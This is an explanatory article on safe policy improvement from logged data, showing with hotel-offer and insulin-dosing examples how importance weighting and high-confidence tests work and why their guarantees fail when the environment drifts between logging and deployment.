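# Safe policy improvement when the environment changes between data logging and deployment

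## What does a safety guarantee computed from logged data promise?

Safe policy improvement is a set of methods for deciding, from logged data alone, whether a new decision rule may replace one that already works. The existing rule might set insulin doses at a clinic or pick the offer each visitor to a retailer's website sees. It has run for months and left a log of its decisions and their outcomes. Trying a new rule on real patients or customers could do harm or cost money. The methods are used to estimate from the log how badly the new rule could plausibly perform, and it replaces the old one only if even that pessimistic estimate is good enough.

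The guarantee holds with a stated probability, usually 95%, and only if the environment in which the new rule will run behaves like the one that produced the log. The calculation relies on this condition, called stationarity, at several points.

### A recommender as a decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, apply it to recommendation systems they built at Adobe. The state $s$ is a list of features describing a user's current visit. The action $a$ is the recommendation shown. The reward $r$ is 1 if the user accepts the recommendation and 0 if not. Transition probabilities describe how likely each possible next visit is, given the current visit and recommendation, and an initial distribution does the same for the first visit. A discount factor $\gamma$,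 between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One user's whole history of visits is a trajectory $\tau$, and its return is the discounted sum of rewards:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a user who clicks on the first and third visits contributes a return of $1+0.81=1.81$. The performance of a policy, $\rho(\pi)$, is the expected return over all users. It is an average, so a new policy can raise it while serving some users worse.

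The notation $\rho(\pi)$ assumes stationarity, because it gives a policy's performance without reference to time. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) describes this assumption as requiring that a decision in a given state always lead to the same distribution of consequences. If users' tastes shift between March and June, a policy has one performance in March and another in June, so there is no single value of $\rho(\pi)$ for a guarantee to refer to.

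### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. For example, suppose a hotel website has two offers, A and B, ignoring repeat visits for now. The behavior policy, which produced the log, shows A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. The candidate policy would show each half the time. Nobody has run the candidate, but the log contains both offers, though in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by multiplying each logged outcome by the candidate's probability of the logged action, divided by the behavior policy's probability of that action.

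| Visit | Offer shown | Behavior policy | Candidate | Weight | Click | Weighted click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | A | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The raw click rate in this log is 0.5. The estimate for the candidate is the average of the weighted clicks, 0.67. A drew one click in three showings and B drew one in its only showing, so an even split should get $(1/3+1)/2$ clicks per showing, which is also 0.67.

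For users who return, the weights of successive decisions multiply:

$$\hat\rho(\pi_c\mid\tau)=R(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the candidate policy and $\pi_b$ is the behavior policy. Averaging this quantity over many users gives an unbiased estimate of $\rho(\pi_c)$, provided the behavior policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take.

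An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the advertising simulator that Theocharous and colleagues used, a trajectory could run to 20 visits. With the probabilities above, a user who saw B twenty times would get a weight of $2^{20}$, about a million, and a user who saw A twenty times would get about 0.0003. A few users can then dominate the average. One common remedy weights each reward using only the decisions made up to and including that step, which lowers the variance without introducing bias. Another adds a learned prediction of the rewards. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that the second approach gave much larger safe improvements on a standard control problem, mainly because policies very different from the old one could not be accepted under plain importance weighting.

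The formula contains no transition probabilities, which looks odd for a method that predicts what users will do. They are absent because they cancel. Writing $d_0$ for the initial distribution and $P$ for the probabilities of rewards and next states, the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the two policies is

$$\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_c)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)}=\frac{d_0(s_1)\prod_t \pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{d_0(s_1)\prod_t \pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

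Because the numerator concerns deployment and the denominator concerns logging, the factors $d_0$ and $P$ cancel only if they are the same in both periods. This is probably the most important use of the stationarity assumption, but the assumption does not appear in the final formula.

Averaging also relies on the assumption that the environment doesn't change, since it treats a click from the first week of the log and a click from the last week as draws with the same expected value. Chandak and colleagues observe that standard methods in effect fit a horizontal line to a policy's performance over time.

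### High-confidence policy improvement

An estimate of 0.67 against a baseline of 0.5 is not enough to justify deploying a policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a procedure that builds on importance weighting. The user supplies the log and chooses a minimum acceptable performance $\rho_-$ and an error probability $\delta$, typically 0.05.

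The procedure first puts a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. It then uses the training set to choose one candidate policy, the one with the best predicted performance among those that look likely to pass the test. If none looks likely to pass, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted lower bound. This search tends to overfit when there is little data, so Thomas and colleagues also offer a version that mixes each policy with the initial one. At a mixing weight of 0.5, if the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixed policy can take it between 20% and 70% of the time.

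The safety test comes next. It computes the importance-weighted returns of the candidate on the test set and, from these, a lower confidence bound. The simplest version uses Student's t-distribution:

$$\text{lower bound}=\bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar X$ is the mean of the $n$ weighted returns and $\hat\sigma$ their standard deviation. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, the procedure returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline keeps running.

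Suppose $\rho_-$ is 0.5 in the hotel example. The four visits in the table give an estimate of 0.67 and a lower bound of −0.44, which is uninformative because a click rate can't be negative. More visits in the same proportions leave the estimate unchanged but raise the bound. With forty visits it is 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the result is still "No Solution Found". With four hundred it is 0.60, and the candidate passes.

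The t-distribution is strictly correct only if the average return is normally distributed, and importance-weighted returns often have a long upper tail. Thomas and colleagues therefore call a procedure "semi-safe" if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption such as normality. A concentration inequality, which is a bound that holds for any distribution within a known range, avoids this assumption but needs far more data. A bootstrap, which resamples the log many times to see how much the average varies, needs the least data. Thomas and colleagues add that when the environment is not stationary, the error from assuming normality may be small compared with the error from assuming a fixed environment.

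#### Why the test set stays out of the search

The procedure holds back four fifths of the data because the search examines many policies. If it tested two policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, it could return a bad policy with probability up to $2\delta$, since each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability up to $\delta$. With twenty bad policies, a 5% error rate each and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and a real search examines many more than twenty policies.

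After the data is split, the algorithm evaluates only one policy on the test set, and it chooses that policy without using the test set. The error probability therefore stays at $\delta$ no matter how many policies the search tried. Overfitting the training set makes the algorithm return "No Solution Found" more often, but it does not lead to more bad deployments.

The guarantee covers one update, so the probability of at least one bad deployment over $k$ successive updates can reach $k\delta$. For ten updates at 5% each, the bound is 50%, although the true probability may be lower. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper, which printed $2\delta$ instead of $k\delta$.

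Splitting the data works less well when effects are small and noisy, because a policy that looks good on one part often fails on the other. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) instead uses all the data both to choose a policy and to test it. The method limits how strongly the choice can depend on any single record, then corrects the confidence bound for the dependence that remains. On data from a large technology company that wanted to personalize its text messages, this raised the rate of finding an acceptable policy by up to 300%.

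#### What the 95% refers to

The probability in a safety guarantee describes how often the procedure returns a bad policy across possible datasets. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues make this explicit in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) by treating the dataset as the only source of randomness. Under a 95% guarantee, if we collected the log again a hundred times and ran the procedure on each, we would expect it to return a bad policy at most five times.

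This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't limit the fraction of deployed policies that are worse than the baseline. If the procedure finds a solution in only ten of those hundred runs, and five of those ten policies are worse than the baseline, the guarantee still holds even though half of the policies that reached users were worse. A procedure that always returns "No Solution Found" also satisfies the guarantee, but it never improves on the baseline.

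In experiments, the methods have usually erred less often than the guarantee permits. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues found no errors in a small gridworld or a simulated marketing task, and an error rate below 0.6% in a simulated car-control problem, where the guarantee allowed 5%. The strict concentration bound needed 900 trajectories to find an improvement in the car problem. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a newer split-and-test method whose candidate policies follow the baseline wherever several near-optimal policies disagree. Over more than 2,000 simulated runs, its error rate stayed at or below 5%, and with about 1,000 or more samples it found improvements more often than the 2015 procedure. All these simulations had fixed rules, so they confirm that the statistics work in a stationary environment but provide no evidence about a changing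 one.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

A second approach restricts the new policy during its construction, without using importance weights. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced this method, abbreviated SPIBB. It counts how often each action occurs in each state of the log. Where the count falls below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability in each state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. SPIBB estimates these values using a model of the environment fitted to the log, and repeats the calculation until the policy stops changing.

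Suppose the baseline policy shows a certain kind of visitor offers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. C has appeared only four times, which is below the threshold of 20, so the new policy keeps its probability at 0.1. The new policy assigns the remaining 0.9 entirely to A or entirely to B.

The copying matters because a guarantee without it needs an enormous log. For the plain approach, which simply picks the best policy in the fitted model, Laroche and colleagues give a sufficient number of observations for every pair of state and action:

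$$N\ge\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\zeta$ is the slack, the shortfall against the baseline that one will tolerate. For a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a discount factor of 0.95, $V_{\max}=1$, $\zeta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 8.2 million observations of each of the 100 state-action pairs.

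SPIBB lets the user pick the threshold instead, but the slack in its guarantee grows as the threshold shrinks. On the same grid, a threshold of 20 leaves a slack more than a hundred times the largest possible return, so the bound is uninformative. At thresholds like that, confidence in the method has to come from experiments. In the original experiments, which used over 100,000 simulated datasets per environment, SPIBB beat the existing algorithms both on average and in safety. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines SPIBB with a filter that bars actions whose worst-case risk of reaching an unsafe state is too high. On four benchmarks, the combination generally did better than SPIBB alone, especially with little data.

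SPIBB's use of counts assumes that the environment is stationary. An observation from last year counts as much as one from last week toward the threshold at which the method stops copying the baseline. SPIBB also fits a single model to transitions of every age, as if they all came from the same environment. In states with little data, the method copies the baseline and does not improve on it, so Galesloot and colleagues call the baseline's safety a critical assumption of SPIBB.

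### Two forms of the guarantee

The procedures above differ in what they measure the new policy against. The 2015 procedure uses a fixed number:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge\rho_-\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

SPIBB uses the baseline's own performance in the true environment, whatever that performance is, less the slack:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge\rho(\pi_{\text{base}})-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

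The first formula counts an answer of "No Solution Found" as a success. In a stationary environment, the two forms are closely related. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set $\rho_-$ to an estimate of the initial policy's performance, which makes the first form approximate the second. However, $\delta$ doesn't account for any error in that estimate, because the test treats $\rho_-$ as exact.

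The two can still disagree on the same log. The method of Sawarni and colleagues has no slack and places a lower bound on the difference between candidate and baseline. For the forty hotel visits, a bound of this kind is 0.03, which is above zero, so the candidate passes, although it failed against the fixed value of 0.5. The results differ because luck in the log, such as a run of eager visitors, moves the estimates for candidate and baseline in the same direction, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the effect.

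The second form can also cover several goals at once. Cho and colleagues require the new policy to keep at least a chosen share of the baseline's value on every outcome that matters, such as user retention and the cost of sending messages. Their baseline can differ from the policy that produced the log.

Like $\rho$ itself, neither form specifies when performance is measured. If $\rho_-$ comes from old logs, the fixed form makes an additional stationarity assumption, because it judges the new policy's future return against the baseline's past return. When the environment changes, the two forms can differ widely, and the choice between them depends on whether the baseline is still a sensible reference. In a short section headed "Stationarity", Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantees are only approximate if the model does not fit exactly, and they note that companies often retrain advertising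 policies every day for this reason.

### Which changes the weights correct

It may seem strange that these methods need an unchanging world, given that their whole purpose is to predict results under conditions that differ from the log. The difference they handle is the one that the new policy itself makes. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, set this out with a medical example in which $Z$ is the patient's situation, $T$ the treatment and $Y$ the outcome. The probability of a record splits into three factors:

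$$P(Z)\;P(T\mid Z)\;P(Y\mid Z,T)$$

Ordinary off-policy evaluation replaces the middle factor, the policy, with the new policy and assumes that the other two factors stay the same. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) also distinguishes a shift in policy from a shift in the distribution of situations, and notes that traditional evaluation allows only for a shift in policy.

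Policy-induced shift can be large. Theocharous and colleagues describe a car maker's website that could show visitors a discount immediately, or first show an attractive finance offer that brings them back several times before they see the discount. The second policy would produce longer histories and more returning users, so its logs would be quite different from the old ones. Importance weighting can still handle this because some users in the old log saw the finance offer first, and it gives them more weight.

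A change in the environment alters one of the other factors. In a context shift, $P(Z)$ changes. For example, the hotel's website might attract more business travelers, while each kind of traveler responds to each offer as before. In concept drift, $P(Y\mid Z,T)$ changes, so the same traveler responds differently to the same offer.

Suppose that B is a spa weekend, and that its click rate falls to 1/6 just after the hotel closes its log, while A stays at 1/3. The candidate, which shows the offers equally often, will now earn 0.25 clicks per visit, less than the 0.29 the old policy would have earned. The weights are still 2/3 and 2, because they depend only on the two policies, so the candidate's estimate from the log is still 0.67. A larger log from the same months would leave the estimate near 0.67 and raise the lower bound closer to it.

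## How does a change in the environment break the guarantee?

The hotel could not tell from its old log that the spa weekend had since lost its appeal. It could notice and correct for some other changes before recording any new clicks. Whether it can do this depends on which part of the environment has changed.

### What can change, and which data reveal it

| Change | What differs from the log | Hotel example | New data needed to see it |
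|---|---|---|---|
| Context shift | Which situations or users appear | More business travelers visit | Features of new visitors |
| Changed transitions | Which state follows a given state and action | Fewer visitors return after seeing offer A | Sequences of state, action and next state |
| Concept drift | The reward that an action brings in a given situation | The same travelers click less on offer B | Rewards |

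A context shift alone can reverse the ranking of two policies. As before, the old policy shows offer A three times in four, and the candidate shows A and B equally often. Suppose leisure travelers click on A 30% of the time and on B 60%, while business travelers click on A 40% of the time and on B 10%. These rates stay the same, but the share of leisure travelers falls from 80% to 20%.

| Visitors | Old policy | Candidate |
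|---|---|---|
| Leisure travelers | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| Business travelers | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Mix in the log (80% leisure) | 0.365 | 0.41 |
| Mix at deployment (20% leisure) | 0.335 | 0.29 |

The hotel can correct the estimate by counting its new visitors of each type. It multiplies each logged outcome by the visitor type's new share divided by its old share. This ratio is 1/4 for leisure travelers and 4 for business travelers, so the candidate's estimate becomes $0.8\times\tfrac14\times0.45+0.2\times4\times0.25=0.29$, which is correct. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) develops this correction for contexts described by many features, where the ratio has to be estimated from the old and new visitors. "Covariate shift" is another name for context shift.

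The correction makes the estimate noisier, because business travelers are a fifth of the log but now carry four fifths of the weight. If tour groups start to arrive and the log contains none, the correction cannot account for them, because there are no records to reweight.

A policy that can tailor its offers is less affected by this kind of change, because showing B to leisure travelers and A to business travelers is best whatever the mix. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) points out that the mix matters again when the policy must come from a restricted class, for example because it has to be easy to interpret. If the hotel must show everyone the same offer, B is better for the old mix (0.50 against 0.32) and A is better for the new one (0.38 against 0.20).

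Concept drift is harder to handle than context shift. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) explain that new contexts are often available in the target environment, so one can measure a context shift, but these contexts carry no information about how rewards have changed. Solozobov (2026) checked this on 1.37 million real loans in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. He changed the outcomes of some loans but left the applicants' features alone, and the readings of four monitors that don't use outcomes did not change at all. This had to happen, since the monitors' inputs were the same as before.

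Rewards can also arrive late. A click comes within seconds, but Solozobov puts the wait for an outcome at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Using simulated data streams, *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) found that a delay in outcomes postponed the detection of concept drift by the same amount. Detection took 1,300 records without a delay, 2,300 with a delay of 1,000 records and 3,300 with a delay of 2,000. The delay did not affect the detection of context shifts.

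Even when rewards arrive quickly, they cover only the actions that the running policy takes. If the old policy almost never shows B, a fall in B's click rate will take a long time to detect, even though the candidate policy may depend on it.

Changed transitions fall between these cases. A clinic can see that a patient's glucose now responds differently to the same dose of insulin without waiting for a long-term outcome, because the next reading is the next state. But it has to compare readings that followed the same dose in the same state, because the overall mix of readings would also change if different patients attended. A new policy can also change the mix of later states just by choosing different actions. This is policy-induced shift, a separate problem that importance weighting already handles.

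Changes also differ in timing. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini et al., 2026) distinguishes abrupt changes from gradual ones, in which old and new conditions overlap for a time, and from incremental ones, which pass through intermediate stages. Changes can also recur, as seasonal tastes do. The safety test from the previous section treats all of these alike because it doesn't use the dates in the log.

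### A candidate that passes while it gets worse

A slow, steady decline in a candidate's performance can make the test fail. Suppose the baseline earns 0.50 per visit every week, and the hotel evaluates a candidate from a ten-week log. The candidate would have earned 0.70 per visit in week 1 and 0.03 less each week after that.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
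| Candidate | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.43 | **0.40** |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

Over the ten logged weeks the candidate averages 0.565, which is above 0.50, so with enough data it passes. The hotel deploys it in week 11, when it earns 0.40. The candidate has been the worse policy since week 8.

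The importance-weighted estimate is correct here, since the candidate would have averaged 0.565 over the ten weeks. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual estimators measure a policy's value as if it had run in the past, and that practitioners then use that value as a prediction.

Collecting more data per week does not fix this problem. Suppose the weighted outcome of a single visit has a standard deviation of 1, and the test requires a 95% lower bound of at least 0.50. The last column below gives the probability, over repeated logs, that the candidate passes. Every pass is an error, because the candidate will earn only 0.40.

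| Visits per week | Typical estimate | Typical lower bound | Probability of a wrong deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.565 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.565 | 0.51 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.565 | 0.55 | Over 99.9% |

The guarantee was supposed to keep this probability at or below 5%. It exceeds 5% even in the smallest log, and it approaches certainty as the log grows. The reason is that the lower bound measures only random error. Shimizu and colleagues split an estimator's mean squared error into two parts:

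$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

The logged average has a bias of $0.565-0.40=0.165$ as an estimate of week 11. More visits reduce the variance, which is $1/n$ for $n$ visits, but do not change the bias. With 10 visits a week, the typical size of the error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 0.193. With 1,000 it is 0.165, and more data will not lower it further. Meanwhile, the confidence interval keeps shrinking around 0.565, so the hotel becomes more certain of an estimate that is too high for week 11.

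A longer log would make things worse. If the same trend went back another four weeks, the candidate's average would rise to 0.625.

Monitoring the candidate's overall average after deployment wouldn't help much either. The average since week 1 stays above 0.50 until week 15, by which time the candidate earns 0.28 a visit. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that, after a shift, a previously safe policy can become unsafe before its long-run performance has visibly fallen.

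The test can also reject a candidate that would improve on the baseline. If a candidate climbs from 0.30 to 0.57 over the ten weeks, its logged average is 0.435, so the test rejects it even though it would earn 0.60 in week 11 on the same trend. Rejecting it does not violate the guarantee, because the hotel keeps running the baseline, but the hotel misses an improvement.

### Why no method can cope with arbitrary change

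The natural repair is to state when performance is measured. Writing $\rho_t(\pi)$ for the performance of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$, Chandak and colleagues ask for a guarantee about an episode $m$ steps after the last logged episode $k$:

$$\Pr\big(\rho_{k+m}(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge\rho_{k+m}(\pi_{\text{base}})\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

An episode is one complete run of the decision process, such as a day of treatment. The formula compares both policies at the same future time, which is the comparison the hotel wanted.

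No useful procedure can satisfy the guarantee for every possible environment. Chandak and colleagues explain that if the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's future performance could be anything between the best and worst possible outcomes, whatever the log contains.

Suppose two hotels behave identically for ten weeks, so their logs follow the same probability distribution. In week 11, the candidate is better than the baseline at the first hotel, but every alternative to the baseline is worse at the second. A procedure that uses only the logs must replace the baseline equally often at both. Any replacement at the second hotel is an error, so to keep its error probability at 5% there, the procedure can replace the baseline at most 5% of the time. The same limit then applies at the first hotel, where the change would have been an improvement.

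The argument doesn't depend on the size of the log or the statistical method, so better estimators or more records wouldn't change its conclusion. A procedure with this guarantee must almost always keep the baseline.

The weekly figures in the ten-week log show the candidate declining, and a straight line through them gives 0.40 for week 11. But the same ten figures are equally compatible with a decline that stops in week 10, or with a recovery to 0.70 when the season changes. Anyone who trusts the line is assuming that the trend continues, which rules out the second hotel. Every guarantee for a changing environment needs some assumption of this sort, so it matters how much the assumption has to exclude.

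### How far can small changes move performance?

A modest-looking assumption is that the environment's rules change only a little from one episode to the next. Chandak and colleagues work out what this implies. For every state and action, take the probability of each possible next state, and add up the absolute changes in these probabilities between consecutive episodes. Let $\epsilon_P$ be an upper limit on this sum, let $\epsilon_R$ be an upper limit on the change in expected reward, and let rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Then, for any policy,

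$$|\rho_k(\pi)-\rho_{k+m}(\pi)|\le Lm,\qquad L=\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R$$

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return depends on how the policy divides its time among the states and on the rewards it collects there. If every reward changes by at most $\epsilon_R$, the discounted total changes by at most $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. A change in transitions can alter the discounted shares of time spent in the states by at most $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Each unit of altered time changes the average reward per step by at most $R_{\max}$, and converting that average to a total return divides by $1-\gamma$ again, which is why $1-\gamma$ is squared in the transition term.

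Take $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\epsilon_P=0.001$ and $\epsilon_R=0$. Returns then lie on a scale from −100 to 100, and

$$L=\frac{0.99\times1\times0.001}{0.01^2}=9.9$$

If a change moves only 0.0005 of probability from some next states to others (the sum counts both the losses and the gains), the bound allows performance to change by up to 9.9 points per episode, about 5% of the scale. The bound applies to each policy separately, so the gap between candidate and baseline could shrink by up to 19.8 points in one episode. After 21 episodes, the bound exceeds the scale's full width of 200 points and no longer rules out any change in performance.

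Long horizons cause most of this. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the same $\epsilon_P$, the bound is 0.09 points, less than half a percent of the range from −10 to 10. Changes in reward matter much less than changes in transitions. At $\gamma=0.99$, an $\epsilon_R$ of 0.001 adds only 0.1 points.

The formula that gives 9.9 points is only slightly pessimistic over a single episode. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the exact worst case for how much a policy's value can differ between two environments with slightly different rules, which is 9.43 points for the numbers above. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which their bound holds with equality, but it uses $\gamma=0$. This makes the transition term zero, so the example shows only that the reward term is tight.

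An environment with two states attains the worst case. Before the change, the policy stays in the first state forever and earns the maximum reward at every step, for a return of 100. After the change, each step has a 0.0005 probability of moving the policy to the second state, which gives the minimum reward and has no exit. This reduces the return to about 90.6.

Over many episodes the simple formula becomes too pessimistic, because it counts the same lost probability more than once. After 20 episodes it allows a change of 198 points, while Lobel and Parr's exact worst case is 99.5, which is still half the scale.

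Most environments are not built around a leak into a trap, and a policy's performance in them will change far less than these limits allow. But a guarantee has to hold for the worst environment that its assumption permits. Chandak and colleagues conclude that assuming the rules change only slightly is not enough, unless the changes are so small that the environment is practically stationary. They instead assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, which they forecast. Other methods still assume a limit on the size of the change, which makes their guarantees pessimistic.

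### How often does the stationary test fail?

The invented ten-week example shows that the test can fail. In 2020, Chandak and colleagues used two simulated environments to measure how often it fails when an algorithm chooses the candidates.

One was a recommender system in which the reward for recommending each product followed a seasonal cycle. The baseline recommended each product with a probability proportional to its initial reward, much as an expert might when first setting up the system.

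The other was a simulator of type 1 diabetes based on one that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. An episode was one day in the life of a simulated patient, in steps of one minute. The policy set the insulin dose before a meal by a formula that doctors use:

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{current glucose}-\text{target glucose}}{CF}+\frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}$$

The two constants, $CF$ and $CR$, have to suit the patient's body. Chandak and colleagues changed the body by moving parameters such as insulin sensitivity back and forth between two known configurations. The baseline's constants were close to optimal for the patient's initial condition.

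Both environments ran at four speeds of change, from 0 (stationary) to 3. The first of the two main methods adapted the 2015 procedure from the previous section to compare the candidate's average past performance with the baseline's. The second, SPIN, fits a trend to each policy's estimated past performance and applies the safety test to the forecast. Both methods aimed to keep the probability of running a policy worse than the baseline at or below 5%.

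Chandak and colleagues ran each method with 1,000 settings of its hyperparameters, the technical choices a user has to make, at each speed in each environment. They ran ten trials per setting in the recommender and one in the slower diabetes simulator. They averaged the results over all the settings because the best setting shows what an algorithm can achieve, but a user who can't find that setting needs to know what the algorithm is likely to achieve.

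The table gives the results for the recommender. Each percentage is how often the method ran a policy worse than the baseline, and the number in brackets is the average improvement over the baseline.

| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes stationarity, with safety test | 0.0% (0.85) | 19.8% (0.12) | 15.3% (0.07) | 11.9% (0.07) |
| Forecasts, with safety test | 0.0% (0.62) | 4.7% (0.28) | 6.4% (0.21) | 6.6% (0.18) |
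| Forecasts, without safety test | 9.4% (0.73) | 37.6% (0.22) | 40.2% (0.16) | 38.6% (0.19) |

In the stationary environment (speed 0), the method that assumed stationarity was safe and made the largest improvement. As soon as the environment changed, its error rate rose to almost four times the target and it lost most of its improvement. The forecasting method made a smaller improvement at speed 0, but at every other speed it had a lower error rate and a larger improvement than the method that assumed stationarity.

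However, it slightly missed the target, with error rates of 6.4% at speed 2 and 6.6% at speed 3. Several approximations could explain the excess. Its confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of unlimited data, and it reused test data from one update to the next. Some of the 1,000 settings also gave it too few terms to fit the seasonal trend. This was deliberate, because real users won't know the right number of terms either. Changing the share of data held back for the safety test made little difference. Across speeds 1 to 3, the error rate was between 3.6% and 5.4% with a quarter of the data held back, and between 4.6% and 7.0% with three quarters.

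The last row of the table shows the effect of forecasting without a safety test. This method produced worse policies in well over a third of cases, roughly double the stationary method's rate or more. Its error rate was 9.4% even when nothing changed. Choosing the policy with the highest forecast favors policies whose forecasts are high by luck, just as in a stationary environment, so a method that accounts for change still needs a test on separate data.

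Like the 95% guarantee, these percentages include time when a method kept the baseline, so the share of bad policies among the replacements may be higher.

Chandak and colleagues report the diabetes results in a graph, without a table of rates. The pattern for safety was the same. The stationary method was safe only while the patient's body did not change, and forecasting stayed near the target. The average improvement was similar for the two methods, because the stationary method sometimes found better insulin settings than forecasting did but also deployed settings worse than the doctor's.

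### Why slow drift was more dangerous

The stationary method's error rate fell from 19.8% to 11.9% as the environment changed faster. One would expect it to rise, since faster change makes the log outdated sooner.

Chandak and colleagues explain that when the environment changes quickly, the returns in the log vary more. The method treats this variation as random noise and widens its confidence interval, so it more often fails to establish an improvement and keeps the baseline.

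The ten-week example shows the same effect if each week provides one observation, as each episode did in the simulations. The rows below all have a logged average of 0.565 and differ only in the speed of the decline.

| Fall per week | Weekly performance, first to last | Lower bound | Decision | Performance in week 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 to 0.52 | 0.547 | Deploy | 0.51 |
| 0.03 | 0.70 to 0.43 | 0.512 | Deploy | 0.40 |
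| 0.06 | 0.835 to 0.295 | 0.460 | Keep baseline | 0.235 |

The slowest decline does no harm, because the candidate is still better than the baseline in week 11. The fastest would do the most harm, but it makes the weekly figures vary so much that the candidate fails the test. An intermediate decline is the dangerous one, because it can make the candidate worse than the baseline by week 11 while changing the weekly figures so gradually that the change looks like noise and the candidate passes.

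Fast change offers protection only by accident, and a company with a large log can't count on it. If each week supplied a thousand separate visits, the interval would be narrow whatever the trend, and even the candidate with the fastest decline would pass.

The error rates measure how often a worse policy ran, not how much worse it was. The stationary method had more frequent violations under slow drift (speed 1) than at speeds 2 and 3, but its average improvement was also higher. A hotel may care mainly about that average, while a clinic will probably care more about the violations.

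Other experiments suggest that slow change is also harder to deal with after deployment. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tested a system that monitors an image classifier and decides when to retrain it. Replacing a sudden shift with a slow one raised the average detection time from 15 to 19 and the recovery time from 58 to 72.

The finding that slow drift is worse applies to the decision to deploy a policy, but not to everything that happens afterwards, because no safety test protects a running policy from a fast change. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) describes simulated robots whose environment drifts while an anomaly detector monitors them. The detector never detected drift below a certain rate. At moderate rates, a hopping robot fell within about 30 steps, but the detector needed about 50 steps of data to raise an alarm. That robot was fragile and fell in about half the runs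 even with almost no drift. Two steadier robots did not fall before the detector raised an alarm.

### What the simulations leave open

The 2020 figures show that a test which works in a stationary environment can exceed its target error rate several times over when the environment changes smoothly. A hotel or a clinic can't use them to predict its own error rate, because the speeds from 0 to 3 are simulator settings that nobody has matched to the rate at which real customers or patients change. Chandak and colleagues urge caution in quoting the results because real change may differ from the simulated kind.

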